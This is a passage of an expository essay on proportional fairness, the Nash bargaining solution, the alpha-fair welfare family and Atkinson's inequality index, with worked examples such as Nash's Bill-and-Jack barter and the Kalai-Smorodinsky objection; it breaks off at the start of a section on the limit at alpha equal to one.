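# Proportional fairness, the Nash bargaining solution and the weighted Nash product

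## Utilities, feasible sets and welfare functions

Proportional fairness, the Nash bargaining solution and the maximisation of Nash welfare all refer to the same rule, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the members' utilities from those a group can reach. Economists derive this rule from a family of welfare functions with a single parameter, alpha, which sets how heavily inequality counts against an outcome. When alpha equals one, the best outcome is the one with the largest product. John Nash had derived the same product in 1950 from assumptions about what two rational bargainers would agree on.

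### Utility, its zero and its unit

A utility is a number that measures how well off a party is under some outcome. The party may be a person, a household, a firm or a data connection, and the measure depends on the problem. In *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, Chen and Hooker (2020) allow utility to be profit, negative cost or any other suitable measure of benefit.

A utility scale requires a choice of zero and a choice of unit. Sometimes the problem determines both. When an engineer divides the capacity of a network link, zero bits per second is a natural zero, and every connection's rate is measured in the same unit. In bargaining theory, neither choice is obvious. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory, in which the numbers represent one person's preferences among gambles. If a function u represents those preferences,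 so does au + b for any a > 0 and any real b. Nash set both bargainers' utilities to zero at the outcome in which they fail to cooperate and left each bargainer's unit free.

That outcome of no cooperation is the disagreement point, written d. If the utility scales don't set it to zero, each party's gain is u − d, and the Nash product is the product of these gains.

Changing the unit of one party's utility can change which outcome has the larger sum, but not which has the larger product. Suppose two parties get 5 and 5 under outcome A, and 12 and 3 under outcome B. B has the larger sum (15 against 10) and the larger product (36 against 25). Measuring the second party's utility in a unit one tenth the size turns its 5 into 50 and its 3 into 30. B still has the larger product (360 against 250), but A now has the larger sum (55 against 42).

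On the first scale, moving the second party's zero to 2, the utility it would have without any deal, reduces its gains to 3 under A and 1 under B. B still has the larger sum (13 against 8), but A now has the larger product (15 against 12). Comparing products therefore requires a meaningful zero but no common unit. Comparing sums requires a common unit but no particular zero, and comparing the lowest utilities requires both a common unit and a meaningful zero.

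The choice of zero can greatly affect which outcome maximizes the product. Suppose two people divide 10 units of money, each person's utility is the amount received, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. The product is largest at 5 and 5. If the second person would instead get 4 without an agreement, the product of the gains is largest at 3 and 7, where each gains 3 over the fallback. Chen and Hooker object to treating the result of bargaining as fair in general, because an unfair starting point can make the result unfair even when everyone bargains rationally.

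### What the parties can reach

The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach together. For two parties, it is a region of the plane with one party's utility on each axis. Budgets, capacities and other limits determine the set's boundary.

Most of the theory assumes that the feasible region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Nash's reason was that the parties can randomize between agreements. If one agreement gives them utilities of 10 and 0 and another gives them 0 and 6, a fair coin toss between the two gives them expected utilities of 5 and 3, the midpoint of the line. Other odds give the other points on it. This works because the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its prizes. In a network, taking turns has the same effect. A link that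 serves one connection for half of every second and another for the other half gives each, on average, half its full rate.

Convexity prevents ties for the largest product. If only two agreements are possible, one worth 4 and 1 to the two parties and the other worth 1 and 4, both products are 4 and the rule does not select between them. If the parties may toss a coin, an expected 2.5 each becomes feasible, with a product of 6.25. More generally, the midpoint between any two different points with the same positive product has a larger product than either, so the best point in a convex set is unique. Nash also assumed that the set is compact, which for a region of the plane means that it is bounded and includes its own edge. This guarantees that a best point exists. Where people cannot split a good, and will not or may not raffle it, convexity fails and ties can occur.

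An outcome is Pareto efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) defines a feasible combination u* as Pareto efficient if no other feasible u gives every party at least as much. On a two-party diagram, the efficient points lie along the upper right boundary. If everyone can gain something, the outcome with the largest product of gains is always efficient, because raising one positive factor without lowering the others increases the product.

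Efficiency alone does little to determine how a resource should be divided. When two people divide 10 units, every division that allocates all 10 is efficient, including one that gives all of them to one person.

### Welfare functions

Choosing among efficient outcomes requires a welfare function, a formula that assigns each combination of utilities a number, with higher numbers for better combinations. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, use mortgage lending to distinguish decisions, utilities and the welfare function. The bank decides how much to lend to each applicant. Each loan gives its applicant a utility, which in one of their models is the size of the loan times the probability of repayment. The welfare function scores the list of utilities, and the bank looks for the loans with the highest score that its funds allow.

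A welfare function's scores matter only for how they rank distributions. Cowell (2006) explains in *Inequality*, for welfare functions over incomes, that applying any increasing transformation to the scores, such as a square root or a logarithm, does not change which distribution is better. If one distribution scores 25 and another scores 9, the first is better, but the scores do not measure how much better.

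The two simplest welfare functions are the sum of the utilities, which gives the utilitarian rule, and the lowest utility, which gives the max-min rule. The product of the utilities falls between them. Splitting 10 units into 5 and 5 gives a product of 25, while splitting them into 9 and 1 gives a product of 9, although the sum is 10 in both cases. Moving t units away from an equal split gives a product of (5 + t)(5 − t) = 25 − t², so the product changes little near equality and falls faster as the split becomes more unequal. Chen and Hooker show the product as the area of a rectangle with one corner at the origin and the opposite corner at the chosen point, which is small relative to the perimeter when the rectangle is long and thin.

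### From products to sums of logarithms

Since log(xy) = log x + log y, the logarithm of a product of utilities is the sum of their logarithms. The logarithm is also an increasing function, so ranking outcomes by this sum gives the same order as ranking them by the product. With natural logarithms, the split of 5 and 5 scores 1.61 + 1.61 = 3.22 and the split of 9 and 1 scores 2.20 + 0 = 2.20, which are the logarithms of the products 25 and 9. Taking the n-th root of a product of n utilities also preserves the ranking, because the root is an increasing function too. The result is the geometric mean of the utilities, a common way of stating Nash welfare.

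Both versions need positive numbers. If one party is at zero, the product is zero however well the others do, and the logarithm goes to minus infinity. Below zero, the product no longer measures welfare sensibly, since two losses multiply to a positive number. The rule therefore applies only to outcomes in which every party is above the zero of its scale.

The logarithm of the Nash product is a sum with a separate term for each party. The logarithm is concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph. Because it is also increasing, each further unit of utility adds less than the one before. Going from 1 to 2 adds 0.69 to the logarithm, while going from 9 to 10 adds 0.11, so an extra unit raises the sum more when it goes to the party with less.

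*Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000) states that, in data networks, the concavity of the function "forces fairness between users". With a straight-line function, total welfare would rise by the same amount whoever got the next unit. With a function that curves upwards, it would rise most if the unit went to whoever was already ahead. Economists reach the same conclusion from a principle about transfers, which Hugh Dalton proposed in 1920. If welfare is a sum with one term per person, and any transfer from a poorer person to a richer one must lower it, then, as Cowell notes, the term has to be strictly concave (concave with no straight stretches).

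There is a risk of counting diminishing returns twice. A person's utility can be a concave function of money, because the tenth thousand benefits that person less than the first. This is a fact about the person, whereas the concavity of a welfare function is a judgement about priority between people. The welfare function applies to utilities that already include any diminishing returns to money.

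### The alpha-fair family

The logarithm is one of many concave functions that could fill the slot. The alpha-fair family puts them in a row. For a chosen alpha of zero or more, each party contributes the term

u^(1 − alpha) / (1 − alpha)  if alpha is not 1,

log u  if alpha is 1,

and the welfare function is the sum of these terms over all parties. At alpha equal to one the upper formula would divide by zero. The logarithm takes its place because it is what the formula approaches there, once one subtracts a constant that has no effect on the choice. Mo and Walrand brought the family into network engineering. *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018) traces it further back, to the economist Anthony Atkinson's work on ranking income distributions.

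Four values of alpha have their own names. The last two columns of the table show the scores for outcomes A and B from above, on their original scales.

| Alpha | What the rule maximises | Names | A: 5 and 5 | B: 12 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | sum of utilities | utilitarian rule, throughput maximisation | 10 | 15 |
| 1 | product of utilities, or sum of their logarithms | proportional fairness, Nash bargaining solution | 25 (product) | 36 (product) |
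| 2 | minus the sum of 1/u | potential delay minimisation, harmonic-mean fairness, TCP fairness | −0.400 | −0.417 |
| without bound | lowest utility | max-min rule | 5 | 3 |

The names for the case where alpha equals two come from computer networks. *Information Theoretic Aspects of Fairness Criteria* uses the term "potential delay" because the time a file takes to arrive is its size divided by the connection's rate, so for files of equal size, minimizing the sum of 1/u minimizes the total waiting time. Princeton University's lecture notes *TCP Congestion Control* use "harmonic-mean fair". *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* uses "TCP-fair", after the Transmission Control Protocol, which governs how fast computers on the Internet send data. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) credits the max-min rule, at the far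 end of the row, to the political philosopher John Rawls.

Outcome B has the higher welfare when alpha is 0 or 1, and A has the higher welfare when alpha is 2 or more, with the switch at about 1.8. Maximizing the product therefore does not guarantee equality. The product is higher at B even though the second party's utility falls from 5 to 3, because the first party's rises from 5 to 12. Moving from A to B multiplies the first party's utility by 2.4 and the second's by 0.6, so the product grows by a factor of 2.4 × 0.6 = 1.44. The name "proportional fairness" comes from a condition on percentage changes of this kind.

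Chen and Hooker interpret alpha more generally, as setting a rate of exchange between parties. If party j has more than party i, welfare stays level when i gains one small unit and j loses (u_j / u_i)^alpha of them. When j has 9 and i has 1, the rate is one for one under the utilitarian rule, 9 to one under the Nash product and 81 to one at alpha equal to two. At alpha equal to ten it is about 3.5 billion to one, which shows why the limit of the family is a rule based only on the utility of the worst-off. The rate is not a basis for choosing a particular alpha, however. Chen and Hooker complain that the parameter has no apparent meaning apart from its role in the formula, which leaves a hospital or a network operator with little guidance on what value to use. Alpha equal to one is presumably appealing in part because Nash's assumptions offer an independent argument for it.

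Raising alpha moves the chosen outcome along the efficient boundary, from the largest sum of utilities to the max-min solution, as *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Energy Resource Allocations* (2024) describes. Maximizing only the lowest utility can select a wasteful outcome. If the utility pairs (3, 3) and (3, 5) are both feasible, for example, the lowest utility is 3 in each, so the rule could select (3, 3). Mo and Walrand avoid this by defining a max-min fair allocation as one where no rate can rise without lowering another that is no larger, so only (3, 5) qualifies.

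### Three vocabularies

The fields that use these tools developed separately and often use the same letter for different things. Economists who study inequality write x for incomes and epsilon for inequality aversion, the parameter engineers call alpha. Bargaining theorists write u for utilities, and many write d for the disagreement point. In Mo and Walrand's network paper, x is a flow rate, d is a delay, and p denotes the weights that let some connections count for more than others. The usual letter for weights, w, is instead the number of packets a sender may have in transit. Chen and Hooker use d for the fallback utilities in their 2020 paper and for the resources to be shared out in their 2022 paper.

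More recent work mixes the vocabularies. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) uses the engineers' formula but calls alpha the inequality aversion parameter, and *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* uses "Nash solution" and "proportionally fair" interchangeably. This is correct as long as both terms refer to gains over the same baseline. Engineers measure gains from a connection that carries no data, while bargaining theory measures them from what each party would have without a deal. These baselines can differ greatly for a party with an outside option.

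## Nash's bargaining solution, 1950 to 1975

Two people who could both gain from a deal often have many such deals open to them and disagree about which to make. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games, rational bargainers should settle on an efficient deal that leaves neither worse off than no deal would, but a range of deals meets that description. Nash wanted a single point in that range, which would determine how much the chance to bargain was worth to each person.

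Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, trace the result to a paper Nash wrote as an undergraduate, for an elective course in international economics, before he knew game theory existed. The version he published in 1950 idealizes the bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's preferences. In its main example, Bill and Jack swap a bat, a ball, a toy, a knife and a few other belongings. Kuhn took these objects as evidence that a teenager had written the paper, and recalled that neither colleagues nor the journal's editor could persuade Nash to change them.

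### Bill and Jack's barter

Bill owns five objects and Jack owns four. They have no money, and the utility of a collection is the sum of the utilities of the objects in it. The table gives Nash's numbers, with the objects ordered by how much Bill values them relative to Jack.

| Object | Owner at the start | Utility to Bill | Utility to Jack | Bill's utility divided by Jack's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
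| book | Bill | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| whip | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| bat | Bill | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| hat | Jack | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| ball | Bill | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| knife | Jack | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| box | Bill | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| toy | Jack | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| pen | Jack | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Bill's belongings are worth 12 to him at the start, and Jack's are worth 6 to Jack. There are 512 ways to allocate the nine objects between them, but we can find the efficient ones without checking them all. We start by giving Bill everything, which is worth 34 to him, a gain of 22. Jack has nothing, a loss of 6. We then transfer the objects to Jack in the order of the table, so that each transfer reduces Bill's utility as little as possible per unit of utility that Jack receives.

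Giving Jack the book changes Bill's and Jack's gains from (22, −6) to (20, −2). Adding any one of the whip, the bat and the hat gives (18, 0), the first point that Jack would accept, and adding the other two gives (14, 4). The ball then gives (12, 5), the knife (6, 7) and the box (2, 8). Adding the toy would give (−2, 9), which Bill would refuse, but a coin toss for the toy gives expected gains of 0 and 8.5. The efficient frontier runs through (18, 0), (14, 4), (12, 5), (6, 7) and (0, 8.5), and lotteries give the straight lines between these points. Taking the objects out of order does worse. For example, giving Jack the knife before the ball moves the gains from (14, 4) to (8, 6), while a lottery between (12, 5) and (6, 7) can give Bill the same 8 and Jack 6.33.

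The products at the five points are 0, 56, 60, 42 and 0. The largest, 60, is at (12, 5), and no lottery gives a larger product. For example, tossing a coin for the ball gives 13 × 4.5 = 58.5, and letting Jack keep the knife with a probability of one tenth gives 11.4 × 5.2 = 59.28. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat in exchange for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gives up goods worth 8 to him and receives goods worth 20, while Jack gives up goods worth 4 to him and receives goods worth 9.

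Moving the ball to Jack lowers Bill's gain by 14% and raises Jack's by 25%, which increases the product. The transfers stop there because moving the knife as well would cut Bill's gain by 50% and raise Jack's by only 40%, which would lower the product. A rule with another alpha, or with unequal weights, could select a different point on the same frontier.

Nash also considered bargainers who have money. Suppose that each utility in the table is the amount of money the bargainer would accept in place of the object. The two can then share the total gain in any proportion, so they should make the trade with the largest total, and the product is largest when they split that total equally. The largest total is 18, from a trade that gives Bill a gain of 14 and Jack a gain of 4. Bill keeps the ball in this trade because he values it more than Jack does. He then pays Jack 5, and each gains 9. In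 pure barter, Bill gives Jack the ball as an inefficient substitute for that payment, since Bill loses 2 and Jack gains only 1.

### The disagreement point

All of these figures are gains over the starting position. Nash assumed that neither party can affect the other without the other's consent, so if Bill and Jack fail to agree, each keeps what he has. Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that any agreement needs both parties, but either one can bring about disagreement alone. The product of gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂), equals the product of the utilities only if both parties' utilities at disagreement, d₁ and d₂, are zero.

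In the barter, the distinction happens to make no difference. After Nash's trade, Bill holds objects worth 24 to him and Jack holds objects worth 11 to him, and 24 × 11 = 264 is also the largest product of final holdings. The results would differ if Bill had owned the pen and the toy from the start, when his belongings would have been worth 26 to him and Jack's worth 4 to Jack. The product of final holdings would still be largest at 24 and 11, because the nine objects are the same, but Bill would refuse that trade because he would lose 2. The product of gains would be largest when each gains 3, which leaves Bill with 29 and Jack with 7. Nash's solution depends heavily on who owned what at the start, which a product of raw utilities ignores.

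The parties can also choose the fallback. Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize with Nash, noted at the seminar that the 1950 paper covers only fixed threats, and that Nash extended the solution in 1953 to cases in which each side first decides what it will do if the talks fail.

### Four assumptions

Nash did not argue for the product directly. He listed conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. A rule here is a function that picks one point from every feasible set that is compact and convex, contains the disagreement point and offers both parties some gain. With the disagreement point at zero, the conditions are these:

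1. Efficiency: the rule never picks a point if another feasible point is better for both parties.
2. Symmetry: if swapping the two parties leaves the feasible set unchanged, they receive equal gains.
3. Freedom to rescale: multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number multiplies that party's payoff by the same number and changes nothing else.
4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the point that the rule picked, the rule picks that point again.

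Nash interpreted symmetry as equal bargaining skill. Kıbrıs notes that without it, the remaining conditions lead to the weighted Nash products. Nash did not number the third condition separately, but implied it by leaving the choice of each bargainer's utility unit open. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, made it an explicit requirement.

Kıbrıs has an example that shows the effect of rescaling payoffs. The European Union and a candidate country bargain over the tariff t, between 0 and 1, that the candidate will charge on imports from the Union before it joins. The Union's payoff is 1 − t, the candidate's is t, and both get zero if the talks fail. The product t(1 − t) is largest at a tariff of one half. Doubling the Union's payoff to 2(1 − t) doubles every product, so the tariff stays at one half. A rule that equalized the two gains would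 raise the tariff to two thirds, even though the Union's preferences had not changed.

Replacing the candidate's payoff t with its square root is a different kind of change, because it describes a candidate that dislikes risk more. The Nash tariff then falls to one third. Kıbrıs cites a general theorem from 1981 that a party's Nash payoff rises when its opponent becomes more averse to risk. This is plausible as a prediction about bargaining, since a nervous negotiator settles for less, but it is harder to defend as a standard of fairness.

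Efficiency is nearly redundant. Roth proved that the other three conditions lead to the Nash product as long as the rule always gives both parties a positive gain. Suppose that the parties can reach any non-negative gains with a sum of at most 8, and that a rule picks the inefficient point (2, 2). If both utilities are measured in units twice as large, every number halves, so the feasible gains sum to at most 4 and the rule must pick (1, 1). But this smaller set lies inside the original one and contains (2, 2), so by independence the rule must also pick (2, 2), which is a contradiction. Roth's proof extends this argument to every inefficient choice.

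The setup also assumes that the rule depends only on the feasible utilities and the disagreement point. Two negotiations with the same feasible utilities and disagreement point therefore get the same answer, even if one is over medicine and the other over concert tickets. This assumption is called welfarism, and Kıbrıs reports that critics of cooperative game theory have objected to it.

### The proof

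For any feasible set, if (a, b) is the point with the largest product of gains, dividing the first party's utilities by a and the second party's by b moves that point to (1, 1). It still has the largest product, which is now 1.

In these units, no feasible point has a sum above 2. Suppose that there were such a point, (x, y). By convexity, every point on the line from (1, 1) to (x, y) is feasible as well. A fraction t of the way along it, the product is

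(1 + t(x − 1))(1 + t(y − 1)) = 1 + t(x + y − 2) + t²(x − 1)(y − 1).

When t is small, the positive middle term outweighs the last one, so the product exceeds 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). For example, if (3, 0) were feasible, the point a tenth of the way there from (1, 1) would be (1.2, 0.9), with a product of 1.08.

The whole feasible set therefore lies on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. Since the set is bounded, Nash could enclose it in a large square that has one side on that line and is symmetric about the diagonal u₁ = u₂. If the parties could reach every point in the square, the solution would be on the diagonal by symmetry and on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 by efficiency, so it would be (1, 1). The real feasible set lies inside the square and contains (1, 1), so by independence (1, 1) is still the solution. Returning to the original units gives (a, b), the point with the largest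 product.

For Bill and Jack, the proof divides Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5. The five corners of the frontier become (1.5, 0), (1.17, 0.8), (1, 1), (0.5, 1.4) and (0, 1.7), with sums of 1.5, 1.97, 2, 1.9 and 1.7. Nash's trade, at (1, 1), gives the two equal gains and the largest total. Every Nash solution has both properties when each party's gains are divided by that party's gain at the solution. These units come from the shape of the feasible set and are not evidence of how much one party's utility matters compared with the other's.

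Once the feasible set touches the line at (1, 1) and stays below it elsewhere, the rest of its shape doesn't affect the proof. Bill and Jack would settle on gains of 12 and 5 whether the most Jack could gain under any agreement was 5 or 10. Most of the later criticism concerns this insensitivity to the set's shape.

### Who should concede

The same product was already implicit in the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen's 1930 theory of how negotiators make concessions. Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, compared Zeuthen's theory with Nash's. According to Bishop (1964), in *A Zeuthen-Hicks Theory of Bargaining*, Harsanyi put Zeuthen's argument into modern utility terms and showed that it leads to the settlement with the largest product of gains.

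Suppose that each party has made a proposal. A party can accept the other's proposal, or can insist on its own and risk a breakdown, which is worth zero. If its own claim is worth p, the other's offer is worth c, and the chance of breakdown is q, then insisting has an expected utility of (1 − q)p. This is better than c as long as q is below

1 − c/p.

Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, call this number the party's risk limit, the highest chance of breakdown the party would accept to pursue its claim. Zeuthen conjectured that the party with the lower limit makes the next concession, because it has less to gain by holding out.

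If Bill proposes the trade worth (14, 4) and Jack the one worth (6, 7), Bill's limit is 1 − 6/14, or 57%, and Jack's is 1 − 4/7, or 43%, so Jack concedes. If Jack now proposes (12, 5), Bill's limit falls to 1 − 12/14, or 14%, while Jack's is 1 − 4/5, or 20%, so Bill must concede. He has no counterproposal that would make Jack concede again.

Suppose the first party proposes (x₁, x₂) and the second proposes (y₁, y₂). The first party has the lower limit when 1 − y₁/x₁ is less than 1 − x₂/y₂, which is equivalent to x₁x₂ being less than y₁y₂. The party whose proposal has the smaller product therefore always concedes, and it can make the other party concede next only by offering a proposal with a larger product than the other party's. Jack's first proposal had a product of 42 against Bill's 56, and his second had a product of 60, the maximum on the frontier.

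This reading makes the product easier to understand than the axioms do. Each risk limit is a ratio of one person's utilities, so the units cancel and nobody has to compare Bill's satisfaction with Jack's. But the reading doesn't explain why the party with the lower limit must give way. A stubborn negotiator could hold out anyway and hope that the other side does the same calculation. Harsanyi's argument is therefore only as good as Zeuthen's conjecture about behavior, until someone derives that conjecture from a model of the negotiation, such as one with alternating offers.

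### Kalai and Smorodinsky's objection

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's assumptions and obtained a different rule. They objected that under Nash's solution a party can lose when its opportunities improve. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* describes this as a case in which the feasible set grows so that the second party could get more at every level of the first party's utility, yet gets less under Nash's solution.

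Under the Nash solution, a party can end up with less even though its possibilities have improved. For example, two parties can choose among agreements worth (20, 0), (15, 15) and (0, 20), or any lottery over them, and get nothing if they disagree. The product of their payoffs is largest at (15, 15). Then an agreement worth (20, 14) becomes available. If the first party gets 20, the second can now get 14 instead of 0. If the first party gets 15, a lottery between (20, 14) and (0, 20) can give the second 15.5 instead of 15. Whatever the first party gets, the most the second can get is at least as high as before. But the largest product is now 20 × 14 = 280, so the second party's payoff falls from 15 to 14.

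This happens because the expansion changes the rate at which the parties can trade utility. In the original set, the second party lost 3 units for each unit that the first party gained beyond 15. After the expansion it loses only 0.3, so the product rises when the first party takes more. The change isn't obviously bad for total welfare, because one party gains a third and the other loses 7%. But if the second party knows that Nash's solution will determine the outcome, it has a reason to conceal or sabotage the new agreement.

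Kalai and Smorodinsky kept efficiency, symmetry and freedom to rescale. They replaced independence with a condition about each party's largest possible gain, which is the most it can gain while the other does no worse than at disagreement. If the feasible set expands and one party's largest possible gain stays the same, the other party must not lose. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions picks the efficient point at which both parties get the same fraction of their largest possible gains. Kıbrıs also credits this rule to Howard Raiffa, who described it in 1953.

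In the example, each party's maximum is 20 both before and after the expansion. The rule gives each party 15 at first and about 15.4 afterwards, so both benefit. In Nash's barter example, Bill could gain at most 18 and Jack at most 8.5. Nash's trade gives Bill 67% of his maximum and Jack 59% of his. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them 62%, with expected gains of about 11.2 for Bill and 5.3 for Jack. They could achieve this by making Nash's trade and adding a lottery that gives Jack a 14% chance of keeping the knife.

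Kalai and Smorodinsky's proof, as Kıbrıs presents it, starts with a smaller set inside the feasible set and expands it, whereas Nash's starts with a larger set and cuts it down. Kalai and Smorodinsky first rescale the utilities so that both maxima are 1, which puts the proposed solution at a point (x, x). The smaller set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (x, x). It is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry select (x, x). Expanding it to the real feasible set leaves both maxima at 1, so neither party may lose, and since (x, x) is efficient, neither can gain without the other losing.

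Only Nash's rule satisfies his four assumptions, and it violates this monotonicity condition, so no rule can satisfy all five. Equalizing the parties' gains preserves independence and monotonicity but makes the outcome depend on the units of utility. Giving one party everything is an unappealing rule, though it violates only symmetry.

### For and against independence

Nash did not name the axiom in his paper. It usually came to be called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", a name that assumes the removed alternatives were irrelevant. Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, prefers "contraction independence", which does not make that assumption.

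The standard case against it goes back to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 book. Let two parties divide 10 units of utility, so that Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution both choose 5 and 5. Then rule out every agreement that gives the second party more than 5. Nash's solution remains 5 and 5, although the second party now gets its maximum and the first gets only half of its own. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves to 6.7 and 3.3. Thomson regards this type of case as a convincing objection, in an introduction that *Independence and Implementation* (2011) quotes. The change removed only agreements that favored the second party, and it seems relevant that the first lost nothing.

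Nash's original defense appealed to consistency. If two rational people would agree that a bargain is fair when many others are possible, they should also be willing to agree beforehand to rule out some of those others, provided the fair bargain remains. This argument works well if the discarded options did not affect what made the original bargain fair. Critics argue that they did, because the second party's hope of getting more than 5 was part of what made an equal split reasonable.

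His later defense is better, though according to Thomson he expressed some misgivings about the axiom in 1953. Negotiators rarely know exactly which agreements are available. They compare a proposed compromise with fairly similar ones, and hardly at all with extreme ones that nobody expects to adopt. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule depends on those extremes. Jack's maximum of 8.5 comes from a lottery in which Bill gains nothing on average, and it is odd that a mistake about the toy's value in that remote case should change who gets the knife.

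Wanting to rank outcomes is another reason to accept independence. Any rule that gives every point a fixed score and picks the highest must satisfy it, because the best point in a large set is still the best in a smaller set that contains it. The sum of gains and the rest of the alpha-fair family work this way wherever the maximum is unique. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not, because it measures each party's gain against a maximum that changes with the feasible set. Anyone who wants a welfare function over utilities has therefore already accepted independence, but an arbitrator who thinks that people's prospects give them legitimate claims has much less reason to accept it.

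Thomson's survey describes several compromises that apply independence only when the contraction is balanced in some sense. One version requires the choice to stay the same only when the contraction leaves both parties' maximum gains unchanged. Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both satisfy this version, so it does not distinguish between them.

Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, derived his solution from axioms and also from a model of the negotiation in which each party acts separately. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn later used the second method to compare Nash's solution with Kalai and Smorodinsky's within one game. In their game, each party makes a claim, and either can reject a compromise and issue an ultimatum, at the risk of ending the talks. The parties reach Nash's solution when they cannot revise their claims, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's when they can revise them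 without limit.

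## Inequality aversion and the limit at one, 1970

Economists also arrived at the same product while measuring income inequality. Their most popular statistic, the Gini index, contains value judgments that few of its users notice, a complaint Creedy (2021) makes in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson’s Measure of Inequality*. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, started with value judgments and derived a statistic from them. He used the alpha-fair family of welfare functions, in which alpha expresses how averse a judge is to inequality. Aaberge (2017) notes that Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969, which Atkinson discovered only after a journal had accepted his article.

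Atkinson's function applies directly to incomes, which have a natural zero and a common unit. Creedy warns that calling its value "social welfare" is slightly misleading, because it reflects a judge's view of a distribution rather than the sum of people's well-being.

### The equally distributed equivalent

A welfare function's scores only rank distributions, so Atkinson converted them back into money. His equally distributed equivalent is the income that, if everyone received it, would give the same welfare as the actual distribution. For n incomes it is

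((y₁^(1 − alpha) + … + yₙ^(1 − alpha)) / n)^(1/(1 − alpha)).

Suppose two people have incomes of 10 and 40. When alpha is 0.5, the formula averages the square roots, 3.16 and 6.32, and squares the result, which gives 22.5. The last column of the table shows Atkinson's inequality index, the percentage by which the equivalent falls short of the mean income.

| Alpha | Equally distributed equivalent of 10 and 40 | Inequality index |
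|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 22.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 20 | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 36% |
| without bound | 10 | 60% |

A judge with an alpha of one would therefore let total income fall from 50 to 40 if that made the two incomes equal. The equivalent is the mean income multiplied by one minus the index. If inequality increases and the index rises from 25% to 30%, mean income therefore has to grow by about 7% to keep welfare the same.

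An earlier index, which Creedy attributes to Aigner and Heins, divided the welfare of the actual distribution by the welfare of an equal one. That ratio can depend on the currency unit. With logarithmic utility, the ratio for incomes of 10,000 and 40,000 is 0.93 when measured in thousands and 0.98 when measured in single units. The equally distributed equivalent is 80% of the mean in both cases.

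The choice of alpha can change which of two income distributions counts as more unequal. Atkinson showed that the ranking of countries by inequality changes substantially as aversion rises. Creedy (2019), in *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion*, gives an example with eight people, whose two lowest incomes are 5 and 10 and whose highest is 1,000. Lowering the 5 to 4 and raising the 10 to 15 reduces measured inequality when alpha is below about 1.6 and increases it when alpha is higher. Measured inequality falls at alpha equal to one because the product of the two incomes rises from 50 to 60, but it rises at two because the sum of their reciprocals rises from 0.3 to 0.317. Creedy concludes that anyone judging a tax reform should try a range of values of alpha.

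### The exchange rate between parties

Atkinson's function adds up one term per person, and its comparisons depend only on relative incomes. These two properties almost determine the formula. Let h(r) be the number of small units that someone r times as well off must lose to cancel a gain of one small unit for the worse-off person. Suppose three people have incomes of 1, 2 and 4. One unit for the poorest offsets h(2) units for the second, and each of those offsets h(2) units for the third, so h(4) = h(2) × h(2). The same reasoning gives h(ab) = h(a)h(b) for other ratios, and the only continuous positive functions with this property are powers, h(r) = r^alpha. Chen and Hooker use this exchange rate, (u_j/u_i)^alpha, to interpret alpha.

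A term whose slope at u is u^(−alpha) produces this exchange rate. Adding up the slopes between 1 and u gives

(u^(1 − alpha) − 1) / (1 − alpha)  if alpha is not 1,

log u  if alpha is 1.

The logarithm is therefore the member of the family whose slope is 1/u, and it fits smoothly between its neighbors.

Atkinson suggested choosing alpha by imagining a leaky bucket that carries money from a richer person to a poorer one. The person choosing alpha decides how much can leak out before the transfer stops being worthwhile. In Creedy's example, one person has twice the other's income and gives up a dollar. If alpha is one, the transfer is worthwhile as long as more than 50 cents arrives. If alpha is 0.2, at least 87 cents has to arrive. If alpha is two, 25 cents is enough.

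When a party's utility u changes by a small percentage, welfare changes by that percentage times u^(1 − alpha). When alpha is one, this multiplier is 1 for everybody, so a 1% gain for one party cancels a 1% loss for another, however unequal they are. Larger changes cancel if the factors by which the two utilities change multiply to one, so doubling one party's utility offsets halving another's. At other values of alpha, the multiplier depends on the party's utility. With incomes of 10 and 40, a 1% change for the richer person counts twice as much as a 1% change for the poorer one when alpha is 0.5, and a quarter as much when alpha is 2.

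### The limit at one

The usual form of the family, u^(1 − alpha)/(1 − alpha), has no finite limit as alpha approaches one. The numerator approaches one while the denominator approaches zero, so the term goes to plus infinity as alpha approaches one from below and to minus infinity as alpha approaches one from above. The table shows this for a utility of 5, whose natural logarithm is 1.609.

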